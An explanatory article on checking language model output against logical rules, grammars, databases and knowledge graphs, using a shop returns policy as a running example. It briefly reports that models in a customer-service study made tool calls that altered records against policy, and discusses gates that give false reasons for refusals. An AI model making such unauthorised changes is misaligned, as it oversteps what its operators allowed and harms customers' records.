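# Checking what language models say and do with logical rules and knowledge bases

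## Facts, rules and derivations

Rule-based checking of AI output is a family of methods in which people write facts and rules in a form that a program can read, and the program tests what an AI system writes or does against them. The rules may cover anything from a comma in a data file to the payments an automated assistant may make. The methods come from mathematical logic, where Gottlob Frege published the first fully formal proof system in 1879, and from computer science, where databases and access control use similar rules. People now also use them to check language models, which work on a different principle.

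A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and to a special symbol that ends the text. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the process repeats until the end symbol is picked. No step checks the text against a record of what is true. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that because models sample from a distribution, they "offer no guarantees of correctness" for the code they write, however plausible it looks.

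Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models produce plausible falsehoods because training and evaluation, like school exams, reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. People who rate answers during training also tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a fluent invention can earn more reward than "I don't know". However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work in which larger models estimated fairly well how likely they were to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Even a good estimate doesn't guarantee that every answer will follow a rule, which is what a pharmacy, for example, may need.

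*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) asked models about the rules that govern who may use which cloud resources. The models explained the rules fluently but could not reason about them precisely enough to be relied on, even when the specification was the model's own explanation. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on simulated customer-service tasks in which the model issues tool calls, which are requests to other programs to change a booking or pay a refund, for example. Whatever the model's size, a well-formed call can still violate the policy, the rules that set which statements or actions an application allows. Without a guard, the models made at least 33 calls that altered records against the policy. They had at most 27 billion parameters, so the count is a poor guide to how the strongest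 systems of 2026 would perform.

### Knowledge bases and closure

To test an output against rules, a program needs the rules in an exact form. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) uses about the simplest form available. Its knowledge base has a domain D, the set of all statements under consideration; a set F of facts, which are statements from D taken as given; and a set R of rules. A rule, written P/c, consists of a set of premises P and a single conclusion c. Once all the premises are available, the conclusion may be added to them. A rule with no premises is an axiom, and its conclusion is available from the start.

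Take a shop's returns policy. A customer has *bought* an order, the purchase falls *within thirty days*, and the parcel is *unopened*. Those are the three facts. There are two rules:

- Rule 1: {bought, within thirty days} / returnable
- Rule 2: {returnable, unopened} / fully refundable

The domain contains these five statements, the statement "return shipping is free", and the negations of all six. A program can work out the consequences in rounds. In each round, it adds every conclusion whose premises it already has.

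| Round | Rules whose premises are all available | New statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 | returnable |
| 2 | Rules 1 and 2 | fully refundable |
| 3 | Rules 1 and 2 | none |

Rule 2 cannot apply until the second round because one of its premises is the conclusion of Rule 1. The third round adds nothing, so the program stops with five statements. These are the closure of the knowledge base, which is everything that follows from its facts by its rules.

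Formally, the closure is the least set that contains the facts and obeys the rules, where a set obeys a rule if it lacks at least one of the premises or contains the conclusion. The definition requires the least set because larger sets can also meet both conditions. For example, adding "return shipping is free" to the five statements gives a set that still contains the facts and obeys both rules, although the sixth statement does not follow from them. A least set always exists because the statements common to all sets that meet both conditions form a set that also meets them.

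Alglave and Cousot list three properties of closure: it contains the starting facts, closing a closed set changes nothing, and adding facts never removes a conclusion. Suppose the customer opens the parcel and a clerk adds "not unopened" to the facts. By the third property, "fully refundable" stays in the closure, because "unopened" is still among the facts. Somebody has to remove the old fact, which amounts to starting a new knowledge base, so Alglave and Cousot attach a time to each knowledge base.

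### What the rules leave open

Neither "Return shipping is free" nor its negation appears in the closure, so the only supported answer is that the policy does not determine whether return shipping is free. A chatbot goes beyond the policy if it promises free return shipping or tells the customer to pay for it.

A claim therefore has one of four statuses, depending on whether the rules yield the claim, its negation, both or neither. Alglave and Cousot take this scheme from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn. To see all four at once, suppose the shop adds two rules, that an unopened order incurs no restocking fee and that clearance goods are not returnable. Suppose also that the order comes from a clearance sale.

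| Claim | Claim derivable? | Negation derivable? |
|---|---|---|
| The order is fully refundable | yes | no |
| A restocking fee is due | no | yes |
| The order is returnable | yes | yes |
| Return shipping is free | no | no |

The clash over "returnable" arises because the shop forgot to make clearance goods an exception to Rule 1, an ordinary drafting error. The clash does not appear in the first row. Rule 2 requires "returnable" but has no condition about its negation, so the refund still goes through. A program that looks up only the final claim will therefore miss the conflict.

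### Hilbert-style systems

The shop's rules are about one shop. Logicians look for rules that hold whatever the subject, and the oldest kind of formal system for the purpose takes its name from the mathematician David Hilbert. A Hilbert-style system has axioms and very few inference rules, often only one, *modus ponens*: from A and "if A then B", infer B. With an arrow for "if … then", two of the usual axioms look like this:

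- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

Both are schemas, patterns in which each letter can stand for any formula, so each one covers infinitely many axioms. Under the first, a statement that holds also holds under any supposition. For example, if the order is returnable, then it is returnable supposing that it is unopened. The second applies modus ponens within a supposition. If A implies "B implies C", and A also implies B, then A implies C.

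*Universal Proof Theory* (Iemhoff and Jalali, 2024) gives a complete example with nine schemas: these two, three for "or", three for "and", and one for contradiction. With modus ponens, they yield intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Adding "A or not A" gives classical logic. A proof in such a system is a sequence of formulas, each of which is an assumption, an instance of a schema, or the result of applying modus ponens to two earlier formulas. These systems fit the format P/c, with assumptions as facts, instances of the schemas as axioms, and one modus ponens rule {A, A → B} / B for every pair of formulas A and B.

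The shop's policy can also be written this way, though the result is longer. Rule 1 becomes the assumption "bought → (within thirty days → returnable)", and deriving "returnable" from it takes two uses of modus ponens, one for each premise.

The schema for contradiction, ⊥ → A, brings a larger change because it lets any formula A follow from a contradiction, written ⊥. Iemhoff and Jalali define "not A" as A → ⊥, so the clearance sale example gives both "returnable" and "returnable → ⊥". Modus ponens derives ⊥ from these two formulas, and applying it again with the schema derives any other formula, such as "free shipping". The conflict affected only one claim in the shop's own knowledge base, but in standard logic it makes every claim derivable, so a program that approves whatever is derivable will approve anything.

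Some authors use the term "Hilbert-style" more broadly. Gurevich and Blass (2023), in *Primal logic of information*, apply it to any calculus "given by rules of inference", counting axioms as rules with no premises. In that sense the returns policy is a Hilbert-style calculus, and so, going by the list in Alglave and Cousot, are grammars, deductive databases and knowledge graphs. Gheorghiu and Gu (2025), in *On the Logical Content of Knowledge Bases*, go further. They start with inferential links between simple statements, before any logic, and define the logical connectives by what a base of such links supports. The broad usage is harmless as long as nobody assumes that what logicians have shown about modus ponens, especially about how hard it is to find proofs, also holds for a returns policy.

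### Checking a derivation and finding one

A derivation is a list of statements in which every line is a fact, an axiom, or the conclusion of a rule applied to earlier lines. For the refund, with the original two rules, it has five lines:

1. bought (fact)
2. within thirty days (fact)
3. returnable (Rule 1, from lines 1 and 2)
4. unopened (fact)
5. fully refundable (Rule 2, from lines 3 and 4)

The program checks the derivation in one pass from top to bottom. At lines 1, 2 and 4 it looks for the statement among the facts. At lines 3 and 5 it confirms that the rule exists and that the premises appear on the cited lines. Those lines must come earlier, which rules out circular arguments. If line 4 were missing, the check would fail at the refund. The work grows with the length of the derivation, and the check is the same whether a lawyer, a language model or a random process wrote the lines.

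Finding a derivation requires a search because the intermediate lines are not given. For the shop, the search is trivial. The domain is finite and every round except the last adds at least one statement, so the rounds must end. A Hilbert-style system has no such guarantee because it has infinitely many axioms. Working backwards from the goal does not help much either. If the last step in proving B was modus ponens, then both A and A → B had proofs for some formula A, but B does not show what A was. A may be longer than B, and each further step back introduces another unknown formula.

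Iemhoff and Jalali note that proving theorems in these systems goes rather quickly once a few general results are in place, but showing that a formula has *no* proof is harder, because it means ruling out every possible one. Likewise, a five-line list is enough to show that the refund follows, but showing that "return shipping is free" does not follow required the whole closure.

The difficulty of the search depends on the rules, and sometimes on a single rule. Gurevich and Blass study primal logic, which grew out of work on access control. For its simplest form, a program can decide whether a conclusion follows from given hypotheses in time proportional to the length of the input. This is possible because primal logic has a weak "if". It introduces A → B only when B itself is available, while ordinary logic also lets one suppose A, derive B under that supposition, and conclude A → B. With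 the ordinary "if" restored, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Adding the standard rules for "for all" and "there exists" as well makes it undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case.

The main reason for pairing a language model with a checker is that checking a derivation is easier than finding one. The model can use any method to search for a derivation, then proposes what it finds. A wrong proposal wastes time, but the checker rejects it.

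### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is a program that decides whether an output or an action follows from, or agrees with, a set of rules. It is *sound* if it accepts only what meets the specification, and *complete* if it accepts everything that does. Neither property is useful alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. What a checker accepts depends on whether it runs during text generation, after the answer, or before an action.

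During generation, the checker works on unfinished text. Before each token, it sets to zero the probability of every token that would make an acceptable text impossible, and the model samples from the rest. In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) call a beginning viable if some continuation turns it into an acceptable whole. Their checker is sound if every token it allows leaves a viable beginning viable, and complete if it allows every such token. Suppose the shop's chatbot may produce only statements from the closure. A sound checker blocks "Return" at the start, since no statement in the closure begins with that word. A complete checker allows both "returnable" and "fully" after "The order is".

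A checker cannot always be both sound and complete. Nagy and colleagues restrict a model to programs in a subset of the language TypeScript that obey its type rules, which prevent errors such as using a piece of text where a number belongs. They note that, for this task, no checker of unfinished programs can provably be both. Their checker is complete, and a separate test of the finished program rejects bad output. Because the checker is not sound, the model can keep extending a program that has no acceptable ending.

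A checker that tests a finished answer usually needs supporting evidence as well as the answer. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) describes a common arrangement that uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. A language model translates a question into logic, the solver returns a verdict with a certificate, a checker examines the certificate, and the model puts the verdict back into words. The checker is sound if it passes a verdict only when that verdict is correct for the formula it was given. If the verdict is that the constraints can all hold, the certificate assigns true or false to each variable, and the checker tests each constraint against those values. If the verdict is that they cannot all hold, the certificate is a proof. Completeness here means that the checker passes every correct verdict that comes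 with a valid certificate. It still rejects a correct verdict without one, which can look like a fault in the checker to a user who only wanted the answer.

Soundness in this sense covers only the derivation. Suppose a customer writes that she opened the box but left the inner wrapping sealed, and the model records "unopened". The five-line derivation has no errors, but the refund may be wrong because of a mistake in formalisation, the translation of ordinary sentences into statements of a logic. Restating the conclusion in ordinary language can also introduce errors.

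Developers sometimes let a second language model judge the answer instead. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that near the limit of its own knowledge, such a judge may reject a good argument, which breaks completeness, or miss a flaw, which breaks soundness. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the accuracy gap between the answers the judge accepted and those it rejected collapsed. A learned judge makes soundness probabilistic (*Position*, 2026). Soundness is not probabilistic when a program such as Lean makes the final check. Lean is a proof assistant whose small trusted core checks formal proofs, including those written by a language model.

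A checker that decides whether to allow an action has to look beyond the text of the request, because permission may depend on the state of the records, on earlier steps, or on whether the customer has agreed. Sankar and colleagues prove that their gate is sound, meaning that any call it allows satisfies the formal policy in the circumstances the gate has on record. This guarantee extends to the real world only if the record is accurate and every call that matters passes through the gate, and the theorem establishes neither condition. The converse property, completeness, means that the gate allows every call the policy permits. Research on preventing programs from leaking secrets uses a similar pair of properties. In *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), a mechanism is secure if everything it outputs is secure, and transparent if it leaves the behaviour of an already secure program unchanged.

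Alglave and Cousot call a safeguard reject-sound if the reason it gives for a refusal is always a check that actually failed. A cautious gate may also withhold permission when a claim is merely unsettled, but it should not report a violation, because it has found none. Free return shipping is unsettled in this way, so the gate may withhold the prepaid label, but "the policy forbids it" would be a false reason.

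## Grammars: rules for the form of a model's output

A grammar is also a set of rules, but its conclusions are about strings of symbols. Kunik (2021), in *Formal Mathematical Systems including a Structural Induction Principle*, uses a small grammar for bracketed sums and products. Without the products, it has three lines, in which L stands for any well-formed expression:

- L → a
- L → [L]
- L → L+L

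Each line is a production. It permits a writer to replace the symbol on the left with the string on the right, and a string belongs to the language if a series of replacements leads to it from L. Read in the other direction, the productions are rules in the format P/c:

- Rule 1: { } / a is an expression
- Rule 2: {x is an expression} / [x] is an expression
- Rule 3: {x is an expression, y is an expression} / x+y is an expression

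Rule 1 is an axiom. The letters x and y stand for any strings, which means that Rules 2 and 3 each cover infinitely many cases, like the schemas of a Hilbert-style system. The string [a+a] has a derivation of three lines:

1. a is an expression (Rule 1)
2. a+a is an expression (Rule 3, using line 1 twice)
3. [a+a] is an expression (Rule 2, from line 2)

The language is the set of all strings that these rules can produce. Grammars for English work the same way. In artint.info's *Applications in Natural Language*, a list of words is a sentence if it consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and further rules define the two kinds of phrase.

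### One format for everything a program can list

The logician Raymond Smullyan studied rules of this kind under the name of elementary formal systems. Kunik's recursive systems generalise them by adding equations and operations. In both, a person writes a finite list of axioms containing variables, and a derivation grows by copying an axiom, putting a string in place of a variable, or applying modus ponens. A statement may concern several strings at once, so the format covers relations as well as languages. Kunik (2022), in *Further Results and Examples for Formal Mathematical Systems with Structural Induction*, defines a relation D between a binary number and the same number written as a row of a's:

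- D(1, a)
- if D(x, y), then D(x0, yy)
- if D(x, y), then D(x1, yya)

Appending 0 to a binary number doubles it, and appending 1 doubles it and adds one. Starting from D(1, a), the second line gives D(10, aa), and the third then gives D(101, aaaaa), so binary 101 is five. Kunik's derivation has nine lines because each substitution takes a separate line.

Recursive systems generate the recursively enumerable relations, which are those whose members a program can list if it may run forever. The theorems of a Hilbert-style system are an example. A program that searches such a list for a string will eventually find it if it is there, but may otherwise never stop, so a user who is still waiting cannot tell whether the string is in the list.

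No cleverer program can settle every case. To prove this, Kunik encodes each recursive system as a string and builds a universal system that derives whatever any of them derives. Suppose that some other system could list everything the universal one fails to derive. Kunik uses it to construct a predicate that holds for exactly those predicates that do not hold for their own encodings. Applied to its own encoding, the new predicate would hold if and only if it did not. The second list therefore cannot exist, and membership is undecidable in general. (Kunik presents the result as a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.)

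A program can decide whether a string belongs to the language if, in every rule, each string in the premises reappears inside the conclusion. The three rules for sums meet this condition. To test [a+a], a program can work backwards and consider only pieces of the string, and a string of five symbols has at most 15 pieces. Kunik proves that under this condition, a program need only look for a derivation whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the string. Modus ponens in a Hilbert-style system breaks the condition because it derives B from A and A → B, and A need not appear in B.

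Context-free grammars, in which each production replaces a single symbol regardless of the symbols around it, can always take a form that meets the condition. Some other systems meet it too, such as the axiom "a" with the rule {x} / xx. This system yields strings of a's with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No context-free grammar can generate exactly this set, but a program can test whether a string belongs to it by halving the string repeatedly. According to artint.info, grammars whose rules can include arbitrary conditions can represent anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. The undecidability therefore applies to them as well.

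### Masking illegal tokens

Grammar-constrained decoding uses a grammar to limit what a language model can write. Developers use it mostly for data that another program will read, often in JSON, a text format for records with named fields. (With the inference rules of a proof system in place of the grammar, the same method can restrict a model to valid steps.) Suppose that a model is writing a bracketed sum and has produced "[a". The next token then takes four steps:

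1. The parser, a program that works out the structure of a text, updates its state. There is one open bracket with a complete expression inside it.
2. From this state, the program finds the tokens that leave the text viable (still possible to complete). Here they are "]" and "+".
3. It masks the other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the rest, dividing each probability by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. The model then samples from the result.

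If four candidate tokens share all the probability, the numbers might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Legal? | After masking | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | 0.50 | no | 0 | 0 |
| ] | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| + | 0.10 | yes | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| a | 0.10 | no | 0 | 0 |

The model's favourite token, the comma, is gone. The closing bracket is still three times as likely as the plus sign.

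Tokens seldom line up with the symbols of the grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a model that writes the operator "bvand" in pieces. After "(" and "bv", the parser has not moved because the operator is incomplete. A second component, the lexer, tracks the unfinished word and narrows it down to "bvand", "bvlshr" or "bvor", so the next letter must be a, l or o.

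Every output the model finishes this way follows the grammar, but the model may not finish. For example, the string "a+a+a+" remains viable however long it grows. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that endless repetition is a failure of constrained decoding in general, including for JSON, and that it happens more often with smaller models.

### How masking changes the odds

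Masking preserves the relative odds of the legal tokens at each step, but it can change the relative odds of whole outputs. Özgü and colleagues show this with a grammar that accepts 17 strings: 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that begins with 1. Without the grammar, a model that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability gives each string a probability of 1/32. If the grammar only removed the illegal strings, each of the 17 would have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, because both digits are legal. The mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other 16 strings has a probability of 1/32.

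According to a formula in *AdapTrack* (2025), masking divides the original probability of a valid output by the total probability of the legal tokens at each step. For 00000, that total is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so masking divides the original probability of 1/32 by 1/16, which gives 1/2. In general, masking therefore favours outputs with steps where the model gave much of its probability to illegal tokens.

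The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and a program discards invalid outputs until one passes. This gives the right odds, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it is inefficient. In the five-digit example, 17 of 32 drafts pass, but under a strict grammar almost none may pass. An exact correction during decoding would multiply each legal token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would produce a valid output. This chance is 1/16 after an initial 0 and 1 after an initial 1, which restores the odds of 1 to 16. For realistic grammars, nobody can compute this chance exactly because it depends on every possible continuation.

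Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. Some methods record the dead ends in earlier samples and steer later ones away from them, and others draw candidates and then reject or reweight them. These methods repeat much of the work for each output. Özgü and colleagues do it once per grammar. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs, note which are valid, and fit a small statistical model that estimates the chance of a valid ending from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. They tested it on Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, using 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits and four database queries. The average times per output, in seconds, were:

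| Method | Bit-string formulas | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| No grammar | 3.40 | 5.16 |
| Masking | 2.97 | 3.86 |
| Masking with the learned correction | 2.52 | 4.78 |
| ASAp, which learns from dead ends | 16.62 | 80.44 |

Masking was faster than unconstrained generation here, which can happen because the total time depends on the length of the output as well as the work per token. The correction brought the probabilities of valid outputs closer to the model's own on 12 of the 14 grammars and three of the four queries. This helps only if the model's own probabilities are good, and the experiment did not measure how many answers were correct.

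*GrammarRL* (2026) makes the correction during training. It keeps the ordinary mask but trains the model with rewards from a frozen model. One of these rewards depends on how well the output predicts the input.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reason less accurately when they must answer in a format such as JSON. Much of the research that followed blamed the mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the mask from the request for a format. They gave models questions in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles under three conditions. For six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the averages over four formats were:

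| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for the format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt asks for the format, with masking | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The request lowered performance by about four percentage points and the mask by less than two, although the mask made far more outputs valid. Better decoding can therefore recover only a small part of the loss. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

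Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. Masking still caused a large loss in one case. GPT-5.4 nano answered 88.9% of the mathematics questions correctly in free text, but its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points with a mask for XML, another data format. It wrote remarks such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of a solution. A mask for JSON did not reduce its accuracy on these questions, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had covered few other formats.

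Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, disputes the idea that format requirements don't harm recent commercial models. On 100 of the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt demanded JSON. A prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose gave 80.7%, so longer instructions were not the main reason for the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% throughout. On a harder competition, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0%, a net loss of seven correct answers out of 133. Fan concludes that requiring a format does harm when the task already takes a model close to its limits.

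Lee and colleagues found that Haiku gained three points on mathematics with a JSON mask, while Fan found a loss. The designs explain at least part of the difference. Lee and colleagues asked for only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's format required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach and verify each step, and much of Haiku's loss came from answers that ran into the length limit. The limit cannot explain all of the losses Fan found, because the older GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when Fan allowed four times the length.

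Others doubt that there is a general effect. Fan cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues, who found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Lee and colleagues cite work in which enforcing a format by masking even made models better at translating sentences into logic, a task where a malformed formula is useless.

Most of the evidence fits the explanation that a format hurts a model's performance when it leaves too little room to reason before answering. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer as a tool call, the model usually wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. Lee and colleagues also report a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning before them, can solve only a narrow class of problems.

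The remedy is to let the model reason first and format afterwards. Lee and colleagues had the open-weight models answer in free text and then convert the answer in a second pass. Accuracy rose significantly over a single pass in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and fell in two. This takes a second call to the model and about twice as many tokens. Letting the models think before they wrote the formatted answer helped in 43 combinations but hurt in 11.

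### Errors over a long answer

Yann LeCun, a machine learning researcher, has made a well-known argument that a model's mistakes must accumulate as its answer gets longer, whatever the format. If each token has a probability p of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−p)^n. For p = 0.001, this is about 0.37 at 1,000 tokens and about 0.00005 at 10,000 tokens. To be right 99% of the time over 1,000 tokens, a model could make only about one error per 100,000 tokens.

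*Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (Monti, Kutz and colleagues, 2024) uses the argument to motivate checking answers against formal knowledge, but adds that accuracy can still be very high if p is small and the answer is not too long. LeCun's slide, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". The formula also assumes that p is the same at every token and that no later token can repair an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the assumption about repair explicitly in its own theory. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra but treats whether real systems meet the assumptions as an open question.

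Whether errors are independent matters a great deal. With p = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens contains one wrong token on average. If wrong tokens always come in runs of ten, the error rate per token is the same, but there is only one run per ten answers on average, so about 90% of answers contain no error.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors do cluster. They say that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that a mistake at one of these key tokens leads the following text to agree with it. They therefore expect accuracy to fall much more slowly than the formula predicts. This requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which they assume and have not fitted to data. Having few key tokens is not enough. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with an error rate of 0.01, and the rest are always right, the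 chance of a correct answer is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, hardly better than 0.37.

Dependence between errors can also make matters worse. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of 2025, without tools, on repetitive tasks such as shifting every letter of a string or adding long numbers. The relation between accuracy and length did not fit constant, independent errors in any of the 19 combinations of model and task setting. Accuracy was nearly perfect for short inputs and then collapsed at a length between 7 and 344 letters, digits or other positions. An error rate measured on short inputs would therefore have greatly underestimated the errors on long ones.

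The assumption that errors are permanent is also at least partly wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts by assuming constant accuracy and no self-correction, but reports that real models' accuracy varies and that they may correct their mistakes. Errors can also be recovered from by using a checker to test repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.37 and the checker is sound and complete, ten independent attempts yield at least one accepted answer about 99% of the time. The true figure would be lower because attempts by the same model are rarely independent, since a gap in its knowledge produces the same mistake each time. The formula is correct under its assumptions, but it does not show that long answers must fail.

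For errors of form, masking reduces p to zero. Errors of content can survive it, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) gives the worrying case as "wrong answer, valid schema", a schema being a description of the fields a record must have. Suppose that the shop's grammar requires a refund record to contain the name of an item and an amount with two decimal places. A customer returns a kettle that cost $40.00, and the model writes:

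{"item": "kettle", "refund": 400.00}

The parser accepts every character, including the extra zero before the decimal point, because the grammar allows any number of digits there. The kettle's price is in the shop's order records, which the parser does not use.

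## Databases and knowledge graphs: checking claims against recorded facts

A program that compares the kettle refund with the shop's order records catches the extra zero. But often no single record answers a question, and the program needs rules for combining several.

### Datalog

A deductive database has rules for deriving new records from old ones. Programmers often write these rules in Datalog, a language that dates from 1977. Suppose the shop records which parts belong to which products:

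- part_of(filter, lid)
- part_of(lid, kettle)
- part_of(X, Z) :- part_of(X, Y), part_of(Y, Z)

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule. Its capital letters are variables, ":-" means "if", and the comma between the premises means "and". The rule means that X is part of Z if X is part of some Y and Y is part of Z. It is recursive because its conclusions can be used as its premises.

Bottom-up evaluation starts from the facts and works in rounds, as with the returns policy, except that the program must also find values for the variables. In the first round, filter, lid and kettle fit X, Y and Z, so the program adds part_of(filter, kettle). The second round adds nothing, so the program stops. If the kettle were also part of a breakfast set, the program would add two statements in the first round and use them in the second to conclude that the filter is part of the set.

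Two restrictions guarantee that evaluation ends. Every variable in a conclusion must also appear in a premise, and a rule may not build new names out of old ones, so conclusions contain only names that are already in the program. Three names allow only 3 × 3 = 9 statements about parts, so the rounds must end, as they did for the returns policy. In general, r relations with at most k places each, over n names, allow at most r × n^k statements. Kunik's rules for binary numbers break the second restriction because they build yy from y, so they can keep producing longer strings.

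### Knowledge graphs and ontologies

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (lid, part of, kettle). In a diagram, the subjects and objects are points and the relations are labelled arrows between them. The largest public example is Wikidata, a volunteer-edited graph with more than 100 million entries.

The rules for a knowledge graph form its ontology, though Mousavi and Termehchy, in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, use "ontology" to mean the facts and the rules together. Each of their rules has a premise and a conclusion, such as "if x is a y and y is a z, then x is a z." From (Obama, is a, President) and (President, is a, Person), it follows that Obama is a person. This rule has the same form as the rule for parts, so a Datalog program can apply it.

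Other rules in an ontology restrict the facts instead of adding to them. A personnel database may require exactly one social security number for each employee. If it holds two for the same person, at least one record is wrong, but the rule does not determine which.

### What a missing record means

Basic Datalog has no negation, so it can derive that the filter is part of the kettle but never that the filter is *not* part of the toaster. A program that checks a model's claims therefore needs a convention for claims it cannot derive. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever does not follow from the knowledge base is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is undetermined. Suppose that the record of order 17 lists a kettle and nothing else, and a chatbot makes three claims about the order:

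| Claim | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a kettle | true | true |
| It contains a toaster | false | undetermined |
| It does not contain a toaster | true | undetermined |

The right choice depends on whether the records are complete. The shop records everything it sells, so it can safely conclude that order 17 had no toaster. It doesn't record everything its customers own, so the same reasoning would lead it to conclude wrongly that most of them have no toaster at home. A database can mix the two conventions by marking some relations as complete and leaving the others open. The returns policy should be given the open-world reading because it leaves the cost of return shipping undetermined.

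The closed-world assumption also changes the logic, because new facts can now remove conclusions. If a clerk adds a toaster to order 17, the third claim in the table stops being true. The assumption can also produce a contradiction if a knowledge base can contain statements with "or". Suppose the shop knows only that a customer ordered a red or a blue kettle. It can't derive from this that the kettle was red, or that it was blue, so the assumption makes both claims false, which contradicts the record.

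Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared 76 facts from the language model GPT-4.1 with Wikidata. Nine of the facts were about who had influenced whom, and none of these matched because Wikidata's coverage of such links is incomplete. A closed-world checker, which treats any claim missing from the database as false, would have marked all nine false.

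The program also reported 26 contradictions, but 24 of them came from lookup errors. For example, it searched for *Hamlet* and found the 1948 film, so it reported a contradiction when checking the claim that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. Such errors can produce wrong verdicts even when the knowledge base is complete and correct.

### Comparing a report with its case file

A checker can also flag a claim as unsourced without marking it as false. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps an expert witness in Germany write damage reports on medical devices for insurers and courts. A language model with 8 billion parameters drafts each chapter, but first a program checks that the case file contains enough information. In one example, the file must contain the device's category and either its type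 and serial number or a description of the damage and the party involved. Otherwise, the program blocks the draft.

After the model has written a chapter, another program extracts the dates, numbers and identifiers from the draft and the file and compares them exactly. It allows for differences in format, so 2024-11-03 matches 03.11.2024. Whole statements rarely match word for word. For these, the program combines five measures of similarity, some based on shared words and others on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It looks for invented material in the draft and for material from the file that the draft omits. Sigloch and Benzmüller planted both kinds of error and ran 100 tests per component:

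| Material | Inventions detected | Omissions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The program has to recognise a date or serial number before it can compare it, so its results depend on how many ways of writing one its patterns cover. This can make the results in the first row low even though the comparison itself is exact. Detection rates don't measure how often a checker wrongly flags correct text. In a small trial, one expert wrote three reports with the system and three without. Total working time was 30% lower with the system, although the final review took twice as long.

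### Using a language model as a source of truth values

HAIMEDA has a case file for every report. Nobody has a complete file of general medical knowledge, and while language models have absorbed much of it, they sometimes contradict themselves. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, therefore place a model inside a paraconsistent logic, one in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The model supplies truth values for atomic statements, which contain no "and", "or" or other logical words, and a separate program does the reasoning. For a statement such as Nonaddictive(valium), the method has four steps:

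1. The program asks the model whether it can verify the statement.
2. In a separate prompt, it asks whether the model can refute the statement.
3. It repeats both questions and takes the majority answer to each.
4. It stores the pair of answers and reuses them whenever the statement comes up again.

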